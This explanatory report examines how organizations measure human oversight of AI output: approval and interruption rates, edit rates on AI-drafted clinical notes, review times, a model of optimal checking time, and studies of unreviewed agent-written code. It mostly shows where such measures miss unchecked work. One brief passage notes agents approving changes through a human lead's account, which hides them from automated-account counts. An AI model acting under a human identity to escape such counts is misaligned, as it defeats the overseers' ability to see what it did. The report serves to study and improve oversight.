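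Approving each step is only one way to supervise an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, drew on millions of interactions to compare new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. Among those with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Judged by approvals alone, experienced users supervise less. But they also interrupted Claude more often while it was working, in around 9% of turns, against 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between the moment Claude starts and the moment it stops.)

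Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving every action in advance and step in when something goes wrong. If so, they are still supervising, but in a different way. The figures fit this account but do not prove it, because people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may have worked differently from the start. Interruptions are also an imperfect count of corrections. When Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the user had received enough help to carry on alone. The interruption rate also does not show whether anyone was watching the other 91% of turns.

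### What an edit does and does not reveal

Handlers often correct a letter and then approve it, and a log of approvals and rejections misses those corrections. Organizations also measure the edit rate, which can mean the share of drafts that someone changes before use or the amount of text changed. An organization that saves both the draft and the final text can calculate these figures automatically. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), for instance, assembled 146,681 sets of a patient's message, an AI draft and the clinician's reply from three months of records at Stanford Health Care. But comparing the draft with the reply can mislead if the clinician ignored the draft and wrote from scratch, because the two will differ greatly even though nobody edited the draft.

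The amount of text an edit changes is a poor guide to its importance. If a claims handler changes "covered" to "not covered" in a 300-word letter, the edit changes 0.3% of the text but reverses the decision. Rewriting 60 words of greeting and farewell in the same letter would change 20% of the text without affecting the decision.

Doctors' visit notes provide some of the best data on editing. Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) studied a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis created 7,545 notes with such a tool. Among the 960 notes with editing figures, the median note had 9.0% of its words changed, and 14.9% of notes had no changes. The physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed.

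The pilot also shows that the amount of editing can be only loosely related to the number of errors. The physicians assessed 356 of the drafts for omissions, inventions and other faults. The three ear, nose and throat doctors reported no concerns about the 26 drafts they assessed, yet the 21 of their notes with editing figures had a median of 34.4% of words changed. The numbers are small, and the two sets may not contain the same notes, but these doctors seem to have rewritten text that they did not consider faulty. British family doctors described a similar pattern. In a survey reported in *Ambient AI in primary care*, 41% of those using AI scribes said they corrected nearly all of the documentation, while 44% said they found errors in only 10% to 30% of it.

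Edit rates depend heavily on whether additions count as edits. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* covered 248 notes for which the AI had written 44,589 words. Doctors added 18,140 words (41% of the AI's total) but deleted only 2,274 (5%). Counting both as edits would suggest heavy revision, although about 95% of the AI's words remained. These counts don't show whether the doctors checked those words and found them right or only typed what was missing underneath.

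### Substance and style

Sorting edits by what they change brings the edit rate closer to a count of corrections. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) sorted 713 edits that 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, made to AI-drafted notes. An edit could fall into several categories: 40.0% involved orders for tests and procedures, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medication and 25.9% diagnoses. Only 7.2% concerned language and style. One edit changed a twice-daily dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to "500 mg".

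Most of these edits therefore changed substance, which is better evidence that clinicians read the drafts than a reworded greeting would be. But Guo and colleagues did not check whether the drafts or the edits were correct, so an edit to a dose may have fixed an error or introduced one. They also sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so we cannot tell from their figures how many errors remained in unedited notes. Substance is also hard to separate from style. The researchers classed a change from "due to" to "likely due to" as style, though it makes the doctor's claim less certain. Their eight coders agreed only moderately, scoring 0.568 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

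Replies to patients' messages can show a different pattern. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine eye surgeons in India to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, by editing an AI draft, and by telling the AI what to change. With the two AI methods, the surgeons made 63 deletions, 43 additions, 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous content and 9 changes of wording. Some of the corrections mattered. For example, one draft told patients that no needle goes into the eye, and a surgeon changed it to say that some steps use needles.

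When editing directly, the surgeons changed 34 of the 144 drafts (23.6%). They had read at least some of the drafts they left alone. One surgeon noticed that a draft told patients to wait a week before washing their hair, where the surgeon would have said two, but left it because it was "not completely wrong". An edit log would not show that disagreement. When the surgeons instructed the AI to make the edits instead, they changed 35.4% of the drafts for the same set of questions, so an edit rate can also depend on the editing tool.

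Despite the low edit rate, the answers were no worse than unaided work. Other surgeons from the study, who did not know how each answer was produced, rated 7 of the directly edited answers as harmful, compared with 14 of those written from scratch. But people can also send bad drafts without editing them.

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors replied to patients' messages with the help of AI drafts. The researchers had put errors in four of the drafts. Depending on the error, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the faulty draft unchanged. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors. These figures imply that roughly a quarter of the faulty drafts were edited but still contained the error when sent. An edit log would have counted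 these as reviewed. The simulation was small, and doctors answering real patients might be more careful or more hurried.

Surgeons in the Indian study left most drafts alone, whereas clinicians using such tools in practice seem to edit nearly every draft they use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots few clinicians used the drafts, which nearly always needed edits. The cataract questions were common ones with standard answers, while a real message may depend on the patient's history. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, in which the drafts often missed clinical context. A high edit rate in such a setting may simply mean that the drafts are poor.

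The minimum number of escaped errors, e − r, also depends on how the insurer counts edits. If it counts only outright rejections, it misses the wrong drafts that handlers repaired, and the minimum comes out too high. If it counts every edit, the bound becomes useless. In the Davis pilot, doctors reported some concern about 32% of the drafts they assessed but edited 85% of notes, which would put the bound below zero.

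The claims team could sensibly compromise by counting an edit as an override only if it changes the decision, the amount or the reasons. Suppose handlers reject 200 drafts and make such changes to another 300. The override rate is then 5%, and with an AI error rate of 10%, the minimum number of escaped errors falls from 800 to 500. Software could reliably detect a changed decision or amount. A person or a second AI would have to classify changes to the reasons, and Guo and colleagues' experience suggests that classifiers will often disagree.

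### Why a rate falls

Organizations often watch how a rate changes, on the reasoning that even a flawed indicator should reveal a change in behavior. But a trend has as many possible causes as a single figure. Suppose the claims team's override rate drops from 6% to about 2% over a year, with the false override rate staying at 0.6%:

| | AI error rate | Catch rate | Override rate | Escaped errors per 10,000 |
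|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6% | 90% | 6.0% | 60 |
| After a year, if the AI has improved | 1.6% | 90% | 2.0% | 16 |
| After a year, if handlers have tired | 6% | 25% | 2.1% | 450 |
| After a year, if the claims are easier | 1.5% | 90% | 1.9% | 15 |

The number of escaped errors falls by about three-quarters in two of these cases and rises more than sevenfold in the other.

The insurer can use data it already has to check whether the claims have become easier. Suppose that at the start 40% of the drafts concerned complicated claims and the rest concerned simple ones. Handlers rejected 12% of the drafts for complicated claims and 1.9% of those for simple claims. If the company later sends all complicated claims straight to specialists and simple claims take their place, the overall rejection rate falls to 1.9%, even though handlers treat simple claims the same way as before. Calculating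 the rate separately for each type of claim would reveal this.

Users can bring about such a shift themselves. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that clinicians often either edited heavily or used the AI only for the sections of a note that they considered reliable. If more of them limited their use in this way, the edit rate would fall even if the AI were no better and clinicians checked its drafts as carefully as before. Staff turnover could also lower a clinic's rate noticeably if one or two heavy editors left, since physicians' averages in the Davis pilot ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

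It is harder to tell whether the AI has improved or its handlers have grown tired, because that requires evidence about e or about results. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the tool's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes it more likely that interventions fell because the tool improved than because staff grew tired, although staff may also have learned to give clearer instructions.

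Anthropic has published no comparable evidence for permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gave the approval rate as 93% in March. By August, the share of prompts that users rejected had fallen from 7% to 3%. Claude may have proposed fewer bad commands, or users may have paid less attention. The mix of prompts was also changing, because the share of users with their own permission rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Those rules remove many routine prompts that users would have approved, which by itself should have lowered the approval rate.

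The timing of a change in the override rate can suggest its cause. If the insurer's rate drops in the week of a software update, the update probably contributed, whereas a slow decline between updates is more likely to come from changes in the handlers or the claims. A rate that falls each afternoon and recovers the next morning suggests fatigue, unless simpler claims tend to arrive in the afternoon.

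Taylor and colleagues recommend that hospitals track both the share of notes that doctors edit heavily and the share they leave untouched, as an early sign of changing vigilance. These two shares are more informative than an average, which could stay at 9% while half the doctors stopped editing and the other half edited twice as much. For the claims team, a sudden rise in untouched drafts would be a good reason to have the specialist decide another sample of claims to see whether e had fallen too.

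## Does the time spent on review show whether anyone checked?

When a handler approves a draft without changes, the time between opening and approval sometimes shows whether anyone read it. If a handler approves a 300-word letter two seconds after opening it, nobody has read it, but if two minutes pass, the handler may have read it or taken a phone call.

### How software measures review time

The simplest measure of review time is the gap between submission and approval. For computer code, it is often the only measure available. If the AI submits a draft at 9:00 and a handler approves it at 11:00, the gap is two hours, but the draft may have spent nearly all of that time in the queue. The gap is therefore only an upper limit on how long the handler looked at the draft.

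Screen logs come closer to measuring review time, because they start timing when someone opens the item. Hospitals have used them widely, since health-record systems log each user's actions with timestamps. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) measured read time from the moment a physician last selected a patient's message to the click that began a reply. If a physician read the message and the AI's draft in the morning, then reopened them in the afternoon to answer, only the afternoon reading would count.

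Analysts also have to decide when an idle user has stopped working. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* found that only 34 of 58 articles that measured active use gave or cited a definition of it. Some relied on a measure from Epic, a maker of health-record software, that treats a user as inactive after five seconds. *Characterizing electronic health record usage patterns of inpatient medicine residents* counted gaps in activity of up to five minutes as working time.

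Suppose one handler reads a letter for 40 seconds without touching the mouse and then approves it. Another opens a letter, takes a four-minute call and then approves the letter without reading it. A timer that stops after five idle seconds would record about five seconds for each of them. If the timer instead keeps running through idle gaps of up to five minutes, it would record 40 seconds for the handler who read the letter and 240 for the one who didn't.

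Researchers usually discard implausible review times. *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray*, for example, excluded 7.5% of its reading times as missing or unreliable. This removes only the extremes, so four minutes spent on a phone call would still look like an ordinary review.

### A time too short for reading

Review time is strong evidence that nobody read an item in full when the total is shorter than the minimum time needed to read it. *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate* measured adults' silent reading at 252 words a minute, and *Perceptual and Cognitive Factors Imposing "Speed Limits" on Reading Rate* cites earlier work that put the best rate for comprehension at about 300. At those rates, a 300-word refusal letter would take 60 to 70 seconds to read. A handler who had it open for five seconds would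 have had to read 3,600 words a minute to finish it.

The insurer should set its minimum below the normal reading time, because handlers don't need to reread standard wording. If 200 of the 300 words are the same in every letter, the other 100 take about 20 seconds to read at 300 words a minute.

The minimum review time also depends on the error. A handler can spot a wrong name in a couple of seconds, but must compare the 100-word explanation with the policy to catch an invented flood exclusion. If the relevant clause has 150 words, the two passages take 50 seconds to read, even if the handler goes straight to the right page. A 25-second review is long enough to catch the wrong name but too short to compare the explanation with the policy, unless the handler knows the clause from memory.

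For more complex work, reading speed gives far too low a minimum, and an organization would do better to time competent reviewers. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reports that experts needed 404 minutes to do a task from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, and 109 minutes to review a finished one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes always giving reviewers more time than a competent reviewer needs, and comparing the median review time with the time available.

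A median can hide many unread items, though. Suppose the claims team spends six minutes on each of the 4,000 drafts it compares with the policy, one minute on each of the 3,500 it only reads, and two seconds on each of the 2,500 it approves unopened. The median is one minute and the mean is about two minutes and 46 seconds. Both look reasonable, although nobody read a quarter of the drafts. It is better to report the share of drafts below the minimum time, which is 25% in this example.

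A very low average, however, proves that most items went unchecked. If handlers averaged 12 seconds over 10,000 drafts, they spent 2,000 minutes in total. If a check takes at least a minute, they could have checked at most 2,000 drafts, even if they spent no time on the rest.

### 1.2 seconds a claim at Cigna

The best-known case of this kind involves the US health insurer Cigna. In 2023 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents showing that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours for 300,000 requests. If opening and reading a patient's file takes even one minute, the doctors could have read the files for at most 6,000 requests in that time, or 2%.

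The software, called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), compared the codes on a claim with Cigna's list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses that justified each one. It was not AI in the current sense. Former employees told ProPublica that when the codes did not match, the claim went to a company doctor, who signed denials in batches without seeing the patient's records. One former doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

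Cigna called the report a gross mischaracterization. It described PxDx as "simple sorting technology" that involves no algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning, and said it covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. According to Cigna, the process automatically paid 94% of the claims it examined, medical directors reviewed those with mismatched codes, and doctors could resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. A fixed rule for matching codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but Cigna is right that it is not machine learning. The 94% figure does not address the main complaint, which was about how the medical directors reviewed the denials.

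One patient's case shows that a second review may not correct the first. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. A different Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying the records showed no earlier deficiency, although it was the test that had revealed he was deficient. An outside reviewer later found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

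Members of Cigna health plans sued the company in federal court in California. In court, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to decide whether certain services were medically necessary. The judge dismissed some claims and let others proceed, including unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). By 24 August 2026, two of the six named plaintiffs remained. In *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed to finish questioning Cigna's witnesses in mid-October and have the plaintiffs file their argument for a class action by 29 October. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027, so the court had yet to decide whether Cigna's reviews were adequate.

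### Why a longer time proves little

Dutch hospital records show that a plausible review time reveals little about whether anyone checked the AI's output. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, analyzed 919 replies by 100 clinicians. The software showed each clinician a patient's message beside an AI draft, and the clinician chose whether to start from the draft or a blank page.

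Clinicians who started from the draft and kept at least a tenth of its text had spent a median of 53 seconds reading before choosing to start from it, compared with 54 seconds for those who then replaced almost all of it. Reading time did not distinguish drafts that clinicians found useful from those they discarded. It also included reading the patient's message, so nobody can tell how much of it went to the draft.

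At the University of California, San Diego, Tai-Seale and colleagues compared physicians with and without AI drafts across 10,679 replies. Access to drafts increased read time by an estimated 21.8% but did not significantly change the time spent writing replies. In the group that got the drafts first, the median read time rose from 26 to 31 seconds. Five seconds is enough to read about 21 words, and one of the drafts printed in the study has 103. But physicians could keep reading after they clicked to start a reply, and some may have rejected a draft at a glance. The increase is evidence that many physicians looked at the drafts, but it doesn't show whether they checked them.

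Even a long review can miss an error. *For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note. It also warns that omissions may be especially hard to catch, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. A clinician could spend all that time improving the wording without noticing that the note leaves out an allergy.

Changes in review time are hard to interpret too. In *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* (Doss, Aryee and colleagues, 2026), one hand surgeon edited AI notes for 68 visits. Editing took an average of 66 seconds for morning visits and 45 seconds for afternoon visits, a drop of about a third. Notes the surgeon wrote from scratch for the same patients took only 9% less time in the afternoon, so easier cases are unlikely to explain the whole drop. The surgeon may have been tired or may have become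 quicker at correcting the AI's usual faults, but the study did not test which.

### Whether time follows the work

A better test is whether review time rises with the length, difficulty and stakes of the item. Someone who approves letters without reading them will spend about the same few seconds on each, while someone who reads at 250 words a minute will spend about 24 seconds more for every extra 100 words. A handler whose time rises by only two seconds per 100 words would have to read the extra text at 3,000 words a minute, so they cannot be reading most of it. This comparison also cancels out fixed delays, such as page loading, because they add the same time to short and long letters.

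The Dutch data show why the test must cover the whole review. Among drafts that clinicians kept in part, the median length was 34 words in the shortest group and 100 in the longest. Reading the extra 66 words should take about 16 seconds, yet the median time before starting a reply was 56 seconds for the shortest group and 55 for the longest. From that figure alone, clinicians appear not to have read the longer drafts in full, but the time from starting a reply to sending it rose from 43 to 145 seconds. Clinicians spent some of that time typing, and they may also have put off some of their reading until they began to edit.

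The claims team could compare letters of similar length to see whether review time rises with difficulty and stakes. Handlers who check carefully should take longer over a claim with three policy documents than over one with a single page, and longer over a $40,000 refusal than a $200 one. The insurer should judge difficulty from the claim itself, not from any label the AI has given it, because handlers may spend longer on a claim just because the AI labeled it difficult.

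In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied software used in breast-cancer screening in Germany. The software tagged some examinations as normal and raised an alert if a radiologist cleared one that it rated highly suspicious. The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds for those with no label and 99 seconds for those that raised the alert. Reading time thus varied with the AI's assessment, and an examination wrongly tagged as normal would probably get one of the shorter readings.

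Examinations tagged normal may also be easier to read, and the study could not time radiologists who worked without the AI. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* compares reading times with and without the AI's results, which the hospital displayed in some months and not in others. Eleven radiologists read normal chest X-rays faster when they could see the results, but their times for abnormal ones did not differ significantly. So seeing a normal result from the AI may itself have shortened some readings.

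Shorter readings did not necessarily make the German screening worse, and spending less time on the examinations least likely to show cancer may have been sensible. The groups that used the AI found 17.6% more cancers per woman screened, after adjustment for differences between groups. The size of the benefit is uncertain because radiologists chose when to use the software and some of the researchers worked for its maker.

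### When a short check is enough

Lijo, an independent researcher who prepared the paper with substantial help from Anthropic's Claude, uses a model from wartime search theory to work out how long a check should take. Suppose a draft contains an error, and a reviewer who looks steadily would need κ minutes on average to find it. The chance of finding it within V minutes is the catch rate:

d = 1 − exp(−V/κ)

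If κ is 5, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. The reviewer finds fewer errors in each extra minute than in the one before.

Let R be the minutes needed to repair an error that the reviewer finds, and c the minutes that an escaped error costs later. Finding an error saves c − R minutes. At the start of a check, the chance of finding an error is about e/κ per minute, where e is the AI error rate, so each minute of checking saves about e(c − R)/κ minutes. Checking is worthwhile only if that saving is more than the minute it takes, which means that e must exceed a threshold:

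threshold = κ/(c − R)

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes, or ten hours. The threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the AI makes errors less often than that, checking costs more time than it saves. Above the threshold, the reviewer should continue until another minute no longer pays for itself, which happens after κ × ln(e/threshold) minutes. Applied to different error rates, the formulas give:

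| AI error rate | Best checking time | Errors caught | Escaped errors per 10,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 85 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 85 |
| 1% | 50 seconds | 15% | 85 |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 50 |

As the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the reviewer spends over 11 minutes less checking each draft, but the same number of errors get through review. Further improvement in the AI reduces that number only once the error rate is below the threshold.

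A 50-second check is therefore the right length if the AI is wrong 1% of the time. If the reviewer believes that rate but the true rate is 10%, a 50-second check misses about 850 errors per 10,000 drafts instead of the expected 85. The overconfident reviewer saves about 12 minutes of review per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. A reviewer who makes the opposite mistake, and thinks the AI is wrong ten times as often as it is, loses only about seven minutes per draft.

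The log shows 50 seconds for both a sensible short check and a careless one, so the insurer needs an independent estimate of e to distinguish them. Showing that e is below 0.85% would take several hundred audits that find no errors.

The result also depends on whose losses the team counts. If each escaped error takes only 60 minutes of the claims team's time and customers bear the rest of the loss, the threshold rises from 0.85% to 10%, so a team that considered only its own time would not check an AI that was wrong in 8% of cases. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. Whatever Cigna's reasons for its process, an insurer that seldom hears about its wrong denials has little incentive to look for them.

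The model simplifies real checks by assuming that each draft has at most one important error, that reviewers never mistake correct text for an error, and that they know the costs. When Lijo tried other patterns of error detection, the formula for the best checking time no longer held, but overconfidence still never led to slower work or fewer escaped errors.

### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers. Each reviewer received a brief with nine financial figures for three companies and could look up the companies' official filings one line at a time. A full check took nine lookups. Lijo told the reviewers to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 10 hours lost, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error (27 minutes divided by 600). Lijo measured checking in lookups instead of seconds, so idle time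 didn't affect the results.

When Lijo told the reviewers the true error rate, they checked more at higher rates, but almost always checked everything or nothing. At a 2% error rate, three in four reviewers made no lookups. At 10% and above, every reviewer checked all nine figures. The model had predicted that checking would increase gradually.

In another part of the experiment, 30% of the briefs contained an error. All 40 reviewers who were told the true rate made at least one lookup, and no brief went out with an error. Of the 40 told that the rate was 3%, 29 looked up nothing, and 22.5% of the group's briefs went out with a wrong figure. Reviewers corrected the figure whenever they looked up a line that exposed the error, so the remaining errors went out because reviewers hadn't looked up those lines. A warning to treat the 3% rate as unverified barely helped. In the group that received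 it, 26 of 40 reviewers noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

Extra checking could also be a waste. In a separate comparison, reviewers who knew nothing about the drafter's error rate checked every line of 20 error-free briefs and found nothing to correct. Drafting and review together took 3.2 times as long as having a stronger model write the brief alone.

The experiment tested one reviewer model on errors that Lijo planted. It provides no direct evidence about people, who may open a policy and still overlook the exclusion. Lijo cites a study of consultants that shows a similar pattern. On a task chosen because the AI handled it badly, consultants who had the AI and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time, compared with 37.7 minutes and 84.5% for those without the AI. The published data do not show whether the consultants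 trusted the AI too much or put in less effort because little was at stake in an experiment.

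## How much AI-written code is merged with little human scrutiny?

Few kinds of work leave as detailed a public record of who checked what as software development. Most organizations keep their letters and case files private, but thousands of software projects work in public. Each pull request shows a proposed change line by line. Automated tests run on the change, and other people can comment on particular lines, ask for corrections or approve it before someone merges it or closes the pull request unmerged. GitHub logs each step with a time and an account name, and anyone can download the log for public projects.

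That record can support very different claims about unchecked AI code, because people often confuse four quantities. Suppose the insurer's own programmers merge 1,000 pull requests in a quarter, and AI wrote 800 of them. Of those 800, 200 have no recorded review, 300 have comments only from an AI reviewer, and 300 have a comment or approval from a colleague. The colleagues read 100 changes closely and skimmed the other 200. All of these statements are then true:

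- AI wrote 80% of the changes.
- 25% of the AI's changes had no recorded review.
- For 37.5% of the AI's changes, the only reviewer was another AI.
- A colleague closely read 12.5% of the AI's changes.

The 80% figure measures how much the programmers use AI and would be the same if they read every line. A change that only software has reviewed counts as unchecked, so 500 to 700 of the 800 changes are unchecked, depending on whether a skim could have revealed the error in question. GitHub does not log whether anyone reads a change, so public studies can estimate how many changes had no recorded review or only an AI review, but not how many a person read closely.

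### Reviews with no person in them

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) analyzes pull requests from AIDev, a public dataset of work by coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. It uses projects with at least 100 stars, which are GitHub users' bookmarks and a rough sign of popularity. Chung and Hassan, who studied the same dataset, report that about 92% of the pull requests date from April to September 2025.

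In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, 71% of the agent-written ones had a recorded review. But in 58% of those reviewed pull requests, every reviewer was an AI. The other 42% had at least one human reviewer, so about 30% of all agent-written pull requests (0.71 × 0.42) had a recorded human review.

| | Agent-written, all projects | Agent-written, projects with both kinds | Human-written, projects with both kinds |
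|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Any human review | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In the same projects, 30.8% of human-written pull requests had any recorded human review, so the 30% figure may mostly reflect how lightly these projects review all pull requests. It does not show that people neglect AI-written code in particular.

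Reviewers' behavior differed more. On agents' pull requests, 26% of their comments were instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human-written pull requests. A developer might give such an instruction after reading the whole change or after glancing at a failed test.

The study's definitions could make its 30% figure understate or overstate how much checking took place. Duma and colleagues treated a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had read it and silently approved it. But they counted "thanks" and "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me") as human review. They also included unmerged pull requests, so the 61.4% with no recorded review isn't the share of merged AI code that went unreviewed.

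### More changes reviewed, with fewer comments

The best evidence on how review of merged code has changed over time comes from Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. They sampled 3,000 public projects that had both agent-written and human-written pull requests, and downloaded the full history of the 2,860 they could still find. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By February 2026, the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for human-written ones. The share of projects that merged every agent-written pull request without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13%.

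The rate also depended on the type of change. Among projects that sometimes skipped review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went in without human review, compared with 41% of refactorings (which reorganize code without changing what it does) and 25% of bug fixes. For human-written changes, the rates ranged from 8% to 14%. Agarwal and colleagues think projects decide which agent-written changes to review according to perceived risk. Skipping review of tests could be a sensible way to save time, since test code doesn't run in the finished product, but a badly written test can let later errors through. Projects that rely on their tests to justify skipping human review therefore have good reason to check those tests.

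Another study appears to show scrutiny declining. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in the AIDev data, totaling 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in their latest tenth, while comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient towards all pull requests.

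Yu and colleagues lean toward habituation as the explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also reduced their comments most. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. The developers of all four main agents updated them during 2025, and the study did not measure code quality. As with the claims team's falling override rate, the data cannot distinguish reviewer habituation from improvements in the AI.

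Both studies can be right, because Agarwal and colleagues measured whether any person took part in a review, while Yu and colleagues measured what regular reviewers did once they took part. A project could review every agent-written change and still spend less effort on each. The studies also cover different periods. The data on individual reviewers end in July 2025, before much of the fall in unreviewed merges.

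### Does the developer who asked for the change count?

When a developer tells an agent to write some code and then reads the result, it is unclear whether the developer is reviewing someone else's work or checking their own. Agarwal and colleagues show how much depends on the answer. They worked out who took part in the review of merged pull requests in each project, and then averaged across projects:

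| People in the review | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Agent-written code gets either more or less independent review than human-written code, depending on whether the agent is counted as an author or a tool. For an agent-written pull request, "the author" here is usually the developer who invoked the agent. If the agent is counted as the real author, that developer is an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agent-written changes had independent review, compared with 48.0% of human-written ones. If the agent is counted as a tool, the developer is reviewing their own work, and the agent-written share drops to 25.4%.

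If the question is only whether anyone checked the output, the developer should count as a reviewer, because a developer who reads AI-written code can find its errors. But the developer's name in the discussion doesn't prove that they read the code. A company that requires a second person to approve each change also wants a check by someone who did not choose the approach, and 25.4% is the relevant figure for that purpose.

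The same choice helps explain one of the highest estimates of unreviewed AI code. In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) added 174,567 human-written pull requests to the AIDev data and counted how many pull requests received no comment or review from any person other than the author. This was true of 79.0% of merged pull requests that people had opened under their own accounts with AI help, compared with 19.8% of merged human-written ones. But of the pull requests that agents had opened from their own accounts, only 1.3% closed without any human feedback.

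Part of that gap probably comes from the counting rule. When a developer asks an agent for code, the developer's comments count as outside feedback if the agent's account opens the pull request, but not if the developer opens it, because the developer is then the listed author. The developer could have read the code equally carefully in either case. The tasks may differ too, and Gao and colleagues suggest that people may use AI mainly for easy ones. Across both kinds of AI pull request, 15,302 of the 24,014 that projects merged, or 64%, had no recorded human feedback from anyone but the listed author.

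Human accounts perform almost all merges. In 29,585 completed pull requests, Chung and Hassan found 54 merges by automated accounts, or 0.24% of all merges, and 33 of those followed a human review. But a person can merge code with one click, without reading it. Of the pull requests made with OpenAI's tools, 76.5% went from preparation to a final outcome without a recorded review step, while 90.3% of Copilot's entered review.

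Chung and Hassan treat the 21 automated merges without a review as an upper limit on how many merges software may have decided by itself. That limit holds only if AI systems act through accounts that identify them as automated. At Bashi AI, where agent sessions approved changes through the technical lead's account, this method would have classified the agents as human.

### Why estimates range from 12% to 84%

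Smaller trackers offer more recent but weaker evidence. Amplifying's *Autonomy*, an index still in development, examined 268 merged agent-written pull requests from projects that belonged to an organization or had at least ten stars. Between 16 July and 14 August 2026, 54.5% had no human reviewer. Even if the sample is representative, its small size means a margin of sampling error of about six percentage points either way.

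The estimates differ largely because they answer different questions:

| Study | AI pull requests | Period | What counted as no human review | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | 33,596 opened | Mostly mid-2025 | No comments, or comments only from AI | 84% |
| Duma and colleagues | 9,616 opened, in projects with both kinds | Mostly mid-2025 | No comments, or comments only from AI | 70% |
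| Gao and colleagues | 24,014 merged | Mostly mid-2025 | No feedback from any person except the author | 64% |
| Amplifying | 268 merged | July–August 2026 | No human reviewer | 54.5% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged, in 2,860 projects | February 2026 | No person in the review, not even the author | About 12% |

The measured review rate also depends on which tools are in the sample. OpenAI's tools produced 65% of the pull requests in the AIDev data, so their users' habits dominate any overall figure. In Amplifying's sample, people reviewed 79.5% of Copilot's merged pull requests but only 32% of Codex's. At those rates, a sample with four merged Copilot pull requests for every one from Codex would show 70% reviewed. Reversing the proportions would lower the figure to 41.5%, with no change in how people review either tool's work.

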